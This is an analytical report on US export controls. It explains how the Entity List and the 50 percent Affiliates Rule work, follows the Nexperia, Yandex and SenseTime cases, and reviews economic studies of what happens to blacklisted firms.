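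The two views are partly compatible, since a company can lose ground abroad while becoming more self-sufficient at home. They differ on what happens next, and some of the evidence should arrive soon. If Beijing allows it, Chinese companies with permission to buy Nvidia's H200 will have to choose between it and Huawei's Ascend chips. If they keep buying Ascend, that would strongly support the stronger-rival view. Sales to foreign customers who can choose freely would be better evidence. The number of working chips Huawei gets from each silicon wafer also matters, because a factory whose chips are mostly defective can supply a national champion but will struggle to compete on price.

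State support makes all of this harder to judge. Suppose a chip costs 100 to make and sells for 90, while subsidies cover 30 of the cost. Huawei would report a profit of 20 on a chip that would lose 10 without them. KPMG audits Huawei's accounts, but the accounts don't show whether a supplier got cheap land from a city government, or whether a state-owned customer chose Ascend because officials told it to. A researcher would need the suppliers' accounts and the terms of state purchases, and would have to compare Huawei with similar Chinese companies that received support but were never listed.

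State support also reduced the pressure on Huawei. Unlike Sandvine, which answered to lenders who wanted their money back, Huawei sold the businesses it could not keep to buyers with public money, and the Chinese government wanted Huawei's chips to succeed. With such support, even a listing that costs a company a quarter of its revenue may not get it to change what Washington objected to.

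## When do ownership rules make technology firms change hands?

Huawei could free Honor from export restrictions by selling it because the Entity List restricted only the companies it named. A 50 percent rule also restricts companies because of who owns them, so an owner can free a subsidiary by selling enough of it, even if the owner won't reform. BIS adopted such a rule in September 2025. Within days, the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia had lost its Chinese chief executive, and its Chinese owner had lost nearly all of its voting rights in the company. A year later, that owner still held the shares. Yandex, the Russian internet company, did sell most of its business under pressure, but the Russian government largely set the terms.

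### How a 50 percent rule counts

The Bureau of Industry and Security modeled its Affiliates Rule, *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), on the Treasury's rule for blocking sanctions. Direct and indirect stakes both count toward the 50 percent ownership threshold, so restrictions pass down a chain of companies. The stakes of different listed owners are added together.

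Suppose a listed firm, A, owns 50 percent of B, and B owns 50 percent of C. The rule applies to B because A owns half of it. B then counts as a restricted owner, so the rule also applies to C, although A's economic share of C is only 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent. If C owned half of another company, D, the rule would apply to D too, although A's economic share of D would be only 12.5 percent.

A 49 percent stake in B would bring neither B nor C under the rule, even if B owned all of C. The table shows these cases and two in which stakes are added together.

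| Who owns what | Companies the rule covers | Listed firms' economic share |
|---|---|---|
| A owns 50% of B; B owns 50% of C | B and C | 25% of C |
| A owns 49% of B; B owns 100% of C | Neither | 49% of C |
| A and another listed firm each own 25% of B | B | 50% of B |
| A owns 30% of B and 60% of E; E owns 20% of B | B and E | 42% of B |

In the last case, E counts as a restricted owner, so its whole 20 percent is added to A's 30 percent.

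The rule can therefore restrict a company in which a listed firm has a quarter of the economic interest but not one in which it has almost half. Although this looks arbitrary, the alternative is to test who really controls a company, which an exporter can't easily tell from a shareholder register. The simpler ownership test misses control without ownership, which is why the Treasury capped Oleg Deripaska's votes as well as his stake when it removed Rusal from its sanctions list. BIS can still list a company below the threshold by name.

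BIS's version is stricter than the Treasury's in one respect. The Treasury generally adds up only stakes held by parties under the same type of sanction, whereas BIS combines the stakes of owners on different lists and applies the strictest restrictions that apply to any of them. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025) gives the example of a company 45 percent owned by a firm on BIS's list of military end users and 10 percent owned by a firm on the Entity List. Because the two stakes total 55 percent, the company faces the broader Entity List restrictions that apply to its 10 percent owner. If that owner were one of the listed Huawei companies, the rule on chips made abroad with American technology could also apply.

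A company in this position can escape the ownership rule if its listed owners sell slightly more than 5 percentage points of their combined stake. This is much harder for a wholly owned subsidiary, because its parent must give up more than half of it and usually loses control.

An affiliate can also ask the End-User Review Committee for an exception. The committee may agree if it finds no significant risk that the affiliate will divert goods to its listed owner, but the vote must be unanimous because an exception changes the owner's entry on the list. Selling enough shares to bring the owner's stake below the threshold requires no vote, so it is more dependable if a buyer can be found.

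Exporters carry much of the burden. An exporter that ships to a covered affiliate without a license breaks the rules even if it did not know who owned its customer. If it can't work out the ownership percentage, it has to resolve the question, apply for a license or find an exception before shipping.

### Six weeks in force, then a bargaining chip

BIS said it needed the Affiliates Rule because listed firms could keep creating new companies, and it had to issue another rule to list each one. The Affiliates Rule took effect on September 29, 2025, with a 60-day license for some dealings, mainly with affiliates in allied countries. On November 1, after trade talks with China, the White House announced that it would suspend the rule. The suspension began on November 10, after the rule had been in force for six weeks. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), BIS expected a year's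 suspension to spare exporters 245 license applications. That is a small number for a rule that covers the majority-owned foreign affiliates of every company on the list. Perhaps most exporters would have dropped the affected customers without applying, since many applications would have faced a presumption of denial.

The 2025 notice also provided for the rule to return automatically on November 10, 2026. On November 9, BIS extended the suspension through January 10, 2027.

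China extended the suspension of its own measures on the same day and for the same two months. It has two lists that resemble the American ones. The broader is the unreliable entity list. Beijing added 11 American firms to it in April 2025, banning them from trading with China or making new investments there, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). The export control list is closer to the Entity List and cuts firms off from dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that China also extended the suspension for firms it had put on that list in April 2025.

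Beijing still uses the export control list in other disputes. In June 2026 it added ten American companies, including the rare-earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, after Washington expanded a list of Chinese military-linked companies. Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) reported that the ban applies to people and institutions anywhere in the world that might pass on Chinese-made dual-use goods. American rules apply to American goods abroad in much the same way.

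A rule that governments suspend and revive as part of trade talks puts less pressure on an owner to sell than a permanent one, because a sale is hard to undo. Suppose a stake is worth 100 if the rule stays suspended and 30 if it returns, and a buyer offers 60. If the rule returns with probability *q*, keeping the stake is worth 100 − 70*q* on average, so the owner should sell only if *q* is above about 57 percent. Each extension of the suspension gives the owner another reason to wait. The subsidiary's suppliers and customers may be less willing to wait, because they need to know now whether they can still trade with it in the coming months.

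### How Nexperia's owner lost control

Nexperia makes simple chips such as transistors, which go into cars and household electronics by the billion. It grew out of the chip business of Philips, the Dutch electronics company, and is based in Nijmegen. Wingtech, a Chinese company that assembled phones for other brands, bought it in stages between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan. The Netherlands did not then have a formal system for screening foreign investments on security grounds, according to Morgan Lewis' *Dutch and German Regulators Scrutinize Nexperia Transactions Amid US Export Pressures* (2025). Nexperia bought a chip factory in Newport, Wales, in 2021, but the British government later ordered it to sell the factory.

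Nexperia's managers saw that their owner, Wingtech, was becoming a problem. In late 2023 they asked the Dutch economics ministry to help Nexperia gain recognition as a Dutch company, according to *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* (van Gerven, 2025). They drew up plans for an independent supervisory board, a Western shareholder and, eventually, a stock market listing. Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder and Nexperia's chief executive, rejected the plans as "unacceptable", according to *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (Dutch News, 2025).

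BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List on December 2, 2024. Within weeks, Wingtech announced it would sell its phone assembly business to Luxshare, a Chinese contract manufacturer best known for making Apple products. Most of the sale went through in 2025. Like Honor, the phone factories were worth more to an owner that wasn't on the list. Wingtech kept Nexperia, which wasn't listed and could still buy American goods.

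That protection would last only until BIS extended its restrictions to subsidiaries. The Dutch government and Nexperia learned in June 2025 that a 50 percent rule was coming, according to Orrick's *China’s Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026), which draws on the later court decision. At a meeting on June 12, according to the minutes, American officials told the Dutch it was a problem that Nexperia's chief executive was still "the same Chinese owner." They said it was "almost certain that the CEO will have to be replaced" if Nexperia was to qualify for an exception. Accounts differ on whether these officials worked for the Commerce Department or the State Department, but both departments vote on exceptions.

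This guidance was more specific than any NSO seems to have received. The officials also asked for less than the ownership rule implied, because Nexperia could apparently keep its Chinese shareholder if it changed its manager. But they did not promise an exception in return, and the manager would have had to agree to a deal that required him to give up his job.

Zhang did the opposite. According to the court, as reported by Dutch News, he dismissed several Dutch managers and replaced them with inexperienced staff. He also ordered Nexperia to buy $200 million of silicon wafers, the discs from which chips are cut, from another of his companies, though Nexperia needed only about a third of them. The judges found conflicts of interest and conduct that "bordered on recklessness." Sterling and Meijer reported for Reuters that Wingtech's lawyers later argued Zhang had a sensible strategy of turning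 Nexperia toward China, the world's largest car market.

Both descriptions could be partly right. If Zhang expected American restrictions to hurt Nexperia's Western business, or expected to lose his job, moving work and money to China would have made sense for him even if it harmed the company. An owner who learns of a restriction months ahead has time to reform, but also time to move valuable assets out. The Dutch government believed Zhang was moving them out. The Dutch economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, alleged in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), that there were plans to close or sharply shrink Nexperia's European factories and research sites once enough knowledge and equipment had moved.

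On September 30, 2025, the day after the Affiliates Rule took effect, Karremans invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 emergency law. The order let the minister block or reverse company decisions that might harm production in Europe. It did not transfer ownership or stop Nexperia's factories from working. The next day, several of Nexperia's directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes within companies, to investigate how Zhang was running the business.

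Within a week, the court suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote, and put all but one of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator. Wingtech's Hong Kong subsidiary, Yuching, still owns the shares. According to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the transfer only removes Yuching's voting majority for the duration of the case. The court left one share under Yuching's control so that it could still attend shareholder meetings and get information.

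### Did Washington cause it?

Karremans denied acting under pressure from any other country, and the court maintained that the minister's order played no role in its decision. Both claims have some merit. The wafer order would have troubled a Dutch judge regardless of US plans, and a European government has its own reasons to keep its last large maker of basic chips.

Still, the American rule very likely made a difference. The Dutch government had known since June what Washington wanted, and told the court that it had been preparing its order before the rule came out. The government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) described an exemption from the Affiliates Rule as one of the things the government had been working for "from day one." The court found indications that Zhang had changed strategy because of the threat of sanctions. Most likely, the coming rule turned a long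 argument over Nexperia's independence into an emergency, and Zhang's response gave Dutch officials and judges legal grounds to act.

Zhang's removal met the American officials' condition, but it did not free Nexperia from the 50 percent rule, because that rule counts ownership and Wingtech still owned all of Nexperia. If the rule returns in January, Nexperia will presumably come under the restrictions again unless the committee grants an exception or Wingtech's stake falls below half.

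### A split that outlasted the orders

China responded on October 4, 2025, by requiring licenses for exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. This worked because the company's European and Asian operations cannot supply customers without each other. Factories in Germany and Britain produce most of the wafers, which then go to Asia, largely to China, for cutting, packaging and testing.

The licenses were slow and uncertain, and Karremans told parliament that some of Nexperia's customers had to halt production. The damage spread because a missing part can hold up production of a car even if the part is very cheap. Relations inside the company also broke down, and the European side stopped supplying wafers to the Chinese side. According to Automotive Logistics' *Semiconductor supply chain disruption*, some carmakers reportedly worked around this by buying wafers in Europe and shipping them to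 the Chinese unit themselves.

All three governments eased or suspended their measures within weeks. China announced exemptions for Nexperia's goods on November 4, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Commerce announced export exemptions for goods produced by Nexperia* (2025). The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule on November 10, and Karremans suspended the Dutch order on November 19, though Nexperia still had to tell his ministry about any transfers of equipment or knowledge.

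But the court's measures remained in place, since they never depended on the minister's order. In February 2026 the judges ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended. Carmakers were still short of chips. By then Nexperia and its Chinese subsidiary were each working to replace what the other had supplied. Nexperia has been adding capacity in Malaysia, the Philippines and outside factories, while the subsidiary has started producing its own 12-inch wafers, according to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*.

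The dispute then went before a second court. In May 2026 Wingtech revealed that it had sued Nexperia and three executives in Dongguan, in southern China, under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. That law forbids anyone to help carry out a foreign government's "discriminatory" measures against Chinese companies, and lets those companies claim damages from anyone who does. Wingtech sought 8 billion yuan in damages, about $1.2 billion. It also asked the court to order Nexperia either to get the Dutch measures lifted or to hand over its operating companies for nothing.

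A private company can't make a minister revoke an order or a court end an investigation, so the demand to do so looks mainly like a way to reach the second demand. Orrick thinks Wingtech wants to force Nexperia to negotiate. The first case under the same law did end in a settlement, within 39 days of the lawsuit, after a Chinese shipbuilding contractor got a court to seize a vessel belonging to a customer that had stopped paying because of American sanctions.

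Nexperia also has assets in China that a court can seize. Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026) reported that in August the Dongguan court froze property worth 2.14 billion yuan, along with Nexperia's stakes in its Chinese subsidiaries. Nexperia (2026) replied that the freeze did not affect its daily operations. That may be true, but only because it had already lost control of the Chinese business. In November Nexperia started its own $2 billion claim in Amsterdam, accusing Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese units of building a rival supply chain, but Wingtech denied the accusation, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026).

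On November 11, 2026, the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw parts of its Chinese lawsuit and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business, with fines of up to €300 million. It also confirmed that the officials running Nexperia could look for a long-term solution. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reported that the officials are now asking investors about buying a majority or minority stake, though they insist that they have not decided to reduce Wingtech's ownership.

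Wingtech says the officials had already proposed a plan called "Two Circles." Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies, while outside investors would control the rest and Wingtech would hold a minority stake. Wingtech called this expropriation. The officials deny that they are currently trying to divide the company, but the plan would take the non-Chinese business outside the Affiliates Rule without a committee vote, because Wingtech would own less than half of it. The officials also cited export controls in several countries as a reason not to return control to Wingtech, so the American rule still seems to be influencing Nexperia's future a year after the rule was suspended.

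Heavy losses haven't persuaded Wingtech to sell Nexperia. Wingtech lost 623 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, compared with a profit of 1.5 billion a year earlier, and its shares had fallen by more than 70 percent since January, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Yicai attributes a 93 percent fall in revenue to the dispute, but part of that fall must come from Wingtech's sale of its phone assembly business to Luxshare during 2025.

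### Yandex sold at half price

Yandex ran Russia's leading search engine and its largest taxi service, but its parent company, Yandex N.V., was Dutch and traded on Nasdaq. In June 2022 the European Union sanctioned Yandex's founder and chief executive, Arkady Volozh, but not the company itself. The EU accused Yandex of promoting state media in its search results and hiding content critical of the Kremlin.

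Volozh resigned the same day. His family trust owned less than a tenth of the parent's shares but held about 45 percent of the votes. Its shareholding was far below the threshold of any 50 percent ownership rule. However, the EU also considers whether a sanctioned person controls a company, so resigning did more to protect Yandex than selling a few shares would have.

In February 2024 the parent agreed to sell its Russian business to a group of local managers and investors for 475 billion rubles (then about $5.2 billion) in cash and the parent's own shares. The deal closed that July. The Russian business had brought in more than 95 percent of the group's revenue.

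The price was so low partly because Russia required sellers from "unfriendly" countries, including the Netherlands, to accept a discount of at least 50 percent from fair value. If the price of 475 billion rubles met that rule, the business was worth at least 950 billion, and the parent's shareholders lost at least 475 billion in value to the buyers. A sanctioning government that pushes a foreign owner to leave can therefore end up enriching investors whom the other side finds acceptable.

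The parent kept a data center in Finland, several young businesses and more than a thousand employees. It renamed itself Nebius Group and now rents out computing power for AI. The EU removed Volozh from its sanctions list in March 2024, after the parent had announced the sale. He had publicly condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine about seven months earlier. He returned to run the company in the summer of 2024.

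The sanctions on Volozh do not fully explain the split. Nasdaq halted trading in Yandex shares in February 2022, just after the invasion, and many of the company's engineers left Russia. A Dutch company could hardly have kept running Russia's main search engine through the war, whoever its founder was. The sanctions probably hastened the split, and they gave Volozh a strong personal reason to leave his old business.

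The result also differs between the two halves of the company. Nebius clearly restructured, with a new business, new markets and no Russian operations. But the EU had complained about search results in Russia, and the search engine went to Russian owners who had even less room to resist their government, so the sale probably made that problem worse.

### Who else has to agree to a sale?

Even when an owner and a buyer agree on a sale in response to a 50 percent rule, the governments where the business and its owner are based can decide whether it happens and who gains from it. Britain made Nexperia give up the Newport factory after the purchase had gone through. Russia allowed the Yandex sale, but at half price. China can withhold export licenses for the factories a buyer would need, and its courts can freeze the shares and assets for sale.

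Price alone can stop a deal. Suppose a subsidiary is worth 100 to an unrestricted buyer and 40 to its listed parent. At a fair price, the parent would sell. But if the parent's government imposes a 50 percent discount and a levy of 15 percent of the full value, the parent receives only 35 (100 − 50 − 15) and does better to keep the subsidiary. To bring about the sale, the government that listed the parent would have to push the subsidiary's value to the parent below 35, doing more harm to a business it may want to save.

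Governments can also make a sale easier. Chinese state money helped buy Honor from Huawei, and Dutch judges have allowed Nexperia's managers to talk to investors over Wingtech's objections. Sandvine's owners had no such trouble because they were American, and neither the US nor the Canadian government had much reason to stop lenders from taking over a company that was about to reform.

Anyone who wants to invest in Nexperia faces conflicting rulings from Dutch and Chinese courts. The Amsterdam court has forbidden Wingtech to use a November 2 ruling from Dongguan to stop Nexperia from selling intellectual property or assets. Wingtech replied that the Dutch decision has no effect in China and that anyone who helps violate the Chinese ruling may face liability there, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). A buyer with no business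 in China could ignore that warning, but the investors who understand Nexperia best are likely to be chip companies and car suppliers, and few of them can risk losing the Chinese market to invest in a transistor maker.

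## What do studies across many listed firms find?

Sandvine, ZTE and Nexperia are well documented because their cases were dramatic, but most blacklisted companies never make the news. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) counts more than 3,300 firms from 88 countries on the Entity List, about a third of them Chinese. Economists have started to measure what happened to larger groups of these firms. They have good evidence that a listing cuts firms off from American suppliers, but they disagree about how much it shrinks firms and whether it leads them to do more research. Very few economists have asked whether the firms changed owners, managers or lines of business.

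Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how much a listed firm changed after its listing, then subtract the change at similar unlisted firms over the same period. If a listed firm's sales rise from 100 to 110 while similar firms' sales rise from 100 to 130, the estimated effect is a loss of 20, even though the firm grew. A reported fall of 50 percent therefore means that a firm ended up with half of what it would probably have had without the listing, not necessarily half of what it had before.

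### Suppliers leave and others replace them

In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a 2024 paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues studied both sides of the broken supply relationships. They identified 92 Chinese companies and institutions that had known suppliers and were on the Entity List or two related lists. They then compared the American suppliers with firms of similar size in the same industry that sold to other Chinese customers.

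The American suppliers pulled back further than the law required. They ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any of the lists, and they formed fewer new ones. The paper reports a decline of 60 to 68 percent in new relationships, but its regression results imply about 40 percent. Either way, this is the best evidence so far that suppliers' caution extends the effects of a designation to firms it doesn't name.

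The suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5 percent, relative to what overall market movements would predict, in the 20 days after a customer's listing. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and together they lost $130 billion. Their revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent, and in the three years after a listing they did not find enough new customers elsewhere to make up for the ones they lost.

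The Chinese firms adapted better. They lost American suppliers but formed roughly 50 to 60 percent more new relationships with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers barely changed. Revenue also rose at their existing suppliers in US-allied countries. Crosignani and colleagues cite ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, which sold more to listed Chinese firms until the Dutch government restricted those exports too.

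This half of the study is weaker than the American half. It rests on only 211 yearly observations of listed firms, and the researchers did not match those firms to others in the same industry. Many listed firms make electronics or telecommunications equipment, industries in which Beijing was already encouraging companies to buy Chinese parts, so some of the switching might have happened anyway. A count of suppliers also doesn't show whether the new ones are as good as the old ones.

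### How much do listed firms shrink?

Albertson and colleagues at MITRE, an American nonprofit research organization, studied the accounts of 149 listed Chinese firms from 2012 to 2024. Compared with similar unlisted firms, their revenue fell by an average of 58 percent, total assets by 36 percent and employment by 33 percent. Cash fell by about half, which suggests that the firms spent their savings before selling factories or dismissing staff. The effect on revenue grew from 35 percent in the first year to 82 percent in the fifth, although the fifth-year figure covers only firms listed before 2020.

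The same firms' solvency, their ability to pay their debts in the long run, did not change significantly. A typical firm in the sample became much smaller but did not obviously come closer to failing, so it was under much less pressure to reform than Sandvine was.

The 58 percent figure needs checking, because another study found nothing similar. In *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, Hayakawa and Yang (2025) examined manufacturing and information technology companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2015 to 2022. They found no significant change in total income in the year a company was blacklisted or the year after. Assets fell by about 6 percent, but that result disappeared when they used a different method.

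The two teams defined a listed firm differently, which may explain part of the gap. Hayakawa and Yang counted every company in a listed firm's corporate group, including affiliates that the restrictions did not legally cover, which would dilute the measured effect. Their sample also excludes private companies, which may find it harder to raise money when suppliers leave. Listed firms plausibly lose sales on average, but the size of the loss is still uncertain.

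Research on Russia, where most measures were financial sanctions, has produced similarly conflicting results. In *The Sword and the Shield*, Ahn and Ludema (2017) studied companies that the United States and the European Union sanctioned from 2014 onward. Compared with other firms, the sanctioned companies lost about a quarter of their revenue, half of their assets and a third of their staff. Subsidiaries in which a sanctioned owner held only a minority stake suffered similar losses. Reducing a sanctioned owner's stake to 49 percent may therefore satisfy a 50 percent rule without bringing back the subsidiary's banks and customers.

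Other studies found smaller or shorter effects. *Smart sanctions*, a 2025 paper by Dzhamilya Nigmatulina that Albertson and colleagues review, even found that sanctioned Russian firms' revenue and capital rose although their imports fell. One explanation is that the Russian government compensated them with subsidies, contracts and loans. Another is that sanctioned firms borrowed more from Russian banks, leaving less credit for other firms. In that case, the sanctions also hurt the comparison firms, which made the sanctioned firms look better by comparison.

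### Do they do more research?

Huawei's research spending rose every year after its listing. Across listed firms, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, found that listing raised research intensity (research spending relative to a firm's size) by 16.58 percent in the following year. They attributed the rise partly to subsidies, but found little effect, or a negative one, on what the research produced.

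The ratio of research spending to assets can rise without any extra research. If a firm keeps spending 10 on research while its assets shrink from 100 to 94, its research intensity rises from 10 percent to about 10.6 percent. Hayakawa and Yang suspected something like this because they found no significant change in spending itself. Shrinking assets are unlikely to explain the whole increase, since a 6 percent fall is too small to produce a 16.58 percent rise. Hu's team also found higher spending in one test, but that test did not correct for how the listed firms differed from the others beforehand.

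The evidence on patents conflicts more directly. In the World Bank paper *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) matched 182 listed firms to patent records and compared those listed from 2013 to 2019 with unlisted firms that had similar patenting histories. Listing reduced patent applications by 9.9 percent, or 14.0 percent after adjusting for quality, measured by how often later patents cited each one. In *Export controls and innovation performance*, Anwar, Hu and colleagues (2024) also matched listed firms with unlisted ones but concluded that listing stimulated innovation.

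The World Bank paper suggests how both could be right about their own samples. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors, while firms without such partners filed more patents after their listing. The average for any group therefore depends on how many of its members relied on American colleagues, and it might be quite different for a newer group. Most Chinese firms now on the list were added in 2020 or later, after the period that Cao and colleagues studied.

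### Why the comparisons can mislead

Hayakawa and Yang found that BIS was more likely to list firms that were more productive or had larger government subsidies. In the MITRE data, listed firms averaged about 700 million yuan in revenue before their listing, nearly five times the average for unlisted firms in the same industries. The researchers narrowed the comparison group until its average was 578 million yuan, and the two groups were on similar paths before the listings.

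Firms matched on revenue may still differ in whatever drew the government's attention, such as military customers or a central place in Beijing's industrial plans. If the listed firms would otherwise have grown faster than the comparison group, the studies understate the damage. They overstate it if foreign governments were dropping the same firms for their own security reasons, because the estimates then include losses that the listing did not cause.

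Subsidies also make the harm from a listing hard to measure, because they often arrive with it. Hayakawa and Yang estimated that government subsidies to listed firms rose by about 23 percent, mainly for those whose license applications faced a presumption of denial. Firms whose applications BIS reviews case by case built up inventories instead, perhaps expecting stricter rules later. A firm's accounts show only the combined effect of the lost supplies and the extra money. A small net loss could mean that the restrictions did little harm, or that they did a lot and Chinese government subsidies offset most of it.

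For a government that wants to impose costs, one of these two possibilities is less disappointing than the other. *The sword and the shield* (Ahn and Ludema, 2019), a later version of the Russian study, found that strategically important firms did better under sanctions than others, and treated the money spent protecting them as a cost to the Russian state. But if the aim is to change a company, the subsidy works against that aim, as state support did in Huawei's case.

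Comparison firms can also gain from a rival's listing. If a listed firm loses 10 units of sales to an unlisted competitor, the gap between them widens by 20, so a researcher who uses that competitor as a benchmark will count the loss twice. Chinese suppliers that replace American ones may inflate the estimates in the same way.

Many listed firms also publish very little financial data. Albertson and colleagues started with 1,227 Chinese entries, found some financial data for 660 and had enough to study only 149, about one in eight. They required at least three years of accounts after the listing, which excluded any firm that collapsed quickly. This weakens their finding that solvency did not change.

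### Why so little is known about restructuring

The studies mostly measure restriction, meaning what firms lost. They barely cover restructuring, meaning a lasting change in owners, managers, markets or lines of business.

| Study | Evidence of restriction | Evidence of restructuring |
|---|---|---|
| Crosignani and colleagues | Lost American suppliers | New suppliers only |
| Albertson and colleagues | Lost revenue, staff and assets | None |
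| Ahn and Ludema | Lost revenue, staff and assets | None |
| Cao and colleagues | Fewer patents and American research partners | Some new research partners elsewhere in Asia |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Possible fall in assets | None, though firms received more subsidies |
| Hu and colleagues | Little or negative effect on research output | Higher research intensity |

The closest thing to a measure of restructuring comes from Russia. The University of Florida's *Sanctions on Russia's businesses haven't worked* (2023) described research in which sanctioned firms suffered modest, temporary losses and then adapted by reorganizing their subsidiaries, changing their supply chains or seeking government help. These changes did not necessarily make the firms behave as Western governments wanted, and reorganizing subsidiaries may have moved business beyond the reach of sanctions.

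Financial data can't distinguish these outcomes. Suppose three listed firms each have revenue of 100. One loses sales of 40 because it can't get parts. Another sells a division that brought in 40, as Huawei did on a larger scale with Honor. The third moves business worth 40 to a new company that isn't on the list. All three report revenue of 60, although the first was restricted, the second restructured and the third continued much as before under another name. Albertson and colleagues acknowledge they could not systematically detect new related companies, so some of their 58 percent may be business that moved rather than disappeared.

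Moody's Orbis, the commercial database used in the MITRE study, includes ownership records, so a researcher could check whether listed firms change their controlling shareholders more often than similar unlisted firms do. Checking for changes in management and product lines would take longer because someone would have to read company filings one by one.

It would be harder to decide which changes count as reform. BIS publishes a reason for each listing, but Albertson and colleagues describe many of these reasons as very generic, with most about preventing Chinese military modernization. A researcher can't easily test whether a firm has stopped the conduct when the notice barely describes it. Removals are also so rare that the MITRE team kept counting removed firms as listed, to capture any lasting stigma. That is reasonable for measuring financial harm, but the results can't show whether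 firms recover after removal, which is what a company deciding whether to reform most needs to know.

### SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu

BIS put these three Chinese companies on the Entity List on the same day in October 2019, accusing them of helping to repress Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. All three made computer vision software, which can recognize faces in photographs and video, and tried to sell shares to the public. They ended up in quite different positions, which an average across firms would not show.

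Megvii applied to list in Hong Kong two months before BIS acted. That application lapsed in 2020, and Megvii applied in Shanghai the next year but withdrew in 2024. Yitu applied in Shanghai in 2020 and withdrew in 2021. SenseTime listed in Hong Kong in December 2021 after a short delay. The Treasury had just put it on a separate list that bars Americans from investing in certain Chinese companies, so it relaunched the sale without American buyers and relied heavily on Chinese state-backed funds.

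The Entity List was not the only cause of all this. It restricts exports, and the immediate cause of SenseTime's delay was the Treasury's ban on investment. Megvii and Yitu were also losing money at a time when Chinese regulators were examining technology companies' share offerings more closely. But the change in SenseTime's investors matters for any later attempt to coerce the company, because Chinese state funds may care more about keeping a domestic AI company in business than about getting it off the list.

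SenseTime also changed what it sells. It launched a family of large AI models in 2023, and by 2024 generative AI, which produces text and images, brought in more than half of its revenue. A study of business lines would count this as a major restructuring, but many AI companies made the same move after ChatGPT became popular, whether or not they were blacklisted. A researcher also could not judge from the new products whether SenseTime had answered BIS's complaint, and would have to find out whether it still supplied or maintained surveillance systems in Xinjiang.

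## How consistently are designations imposed, enforced and lifted?

A firm deciding whether to give up a customer has to guess how likely the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is to add it to the Entity List, punish suppliers that keep selling to it, and remove it from the list if it reforms. Since late 2025, the chance of a listing has depended heavily on trade talks with China. Fines for suppliers have been large but few, and Sandvine remains the only well-documented case of a technology company getting off the list by reforming.

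### Who gets listed, and when?

The Entity List covered more than 3,400 parties in September 2025, according to Kharon, which sells sanctions data. OpenSanctions' public database, *BIS Entity List (EL) JSON*, contains about 3,200, including 32 people and 19 addresses. Counts can differ because some firms appear under several countries, as Sandvine did, or under several names.

The pace of additions has varied much more than the total. The table's figures for 2026 come from the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026), and the rest come from *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2026), a review by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

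| Period | Parties added |
|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | 110 a year on average |
| 2022–2024 | 507 a year on average |
| 2024 | 523 |
| 2025 | 183 |
| January–June 2026 | 0 |

Russia's invasion of Ukraine explains much of the rise after 2021. From 2022 to 2024, BIS added an average of 243 Russian entities a year. In 2025 it added none, though it listed five companies in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and India for violating US restrictions on Russia. Russian arms makers had hardly changed their conduct, and CNAS linked the lack of new Russian listings to the administration's peace negotiations with Moscow.

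Listings of Chinese firms lasted longer. They made up 263 of the 523 additions in 2024, according to CNAS (2025), and 95 of the 143 that the Trump administration made in 2025. Trump and Xi met in October 2025 and agreed to a truce in their trade war. BIS had added parties every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but Koren and Spicher (2026) found in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* that it had added none in the eight months to June 26, 2026.

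A long pause also makes the existing list less useful, because listed firms change their names. BIS listed Tenco Technology Company in 2019 for trying to buy American electronics for Iranian weapons. It revised the entry in 2022 and again in 2024, after Tenco adopted new names that seemed unrelated to the old one. An exporter that screened its customers against an outdated entry could have sold to Tenco without realizing it.

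### The companies BIS held back

*DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail in June, reported that BIS had held off listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks. The interagency committee that decides on listings had approved listing DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, and CXMT, China's leading memory chip maker, in 2025. One source said that at least 75 of the Chinese companies awaiting listing worked on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models. Others were suppliers for the Russian drones that came down in Poland in September 2025.

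People familiar with the matter said Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had tried since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. BIS did not directly answer Reuters' questions about the delay.

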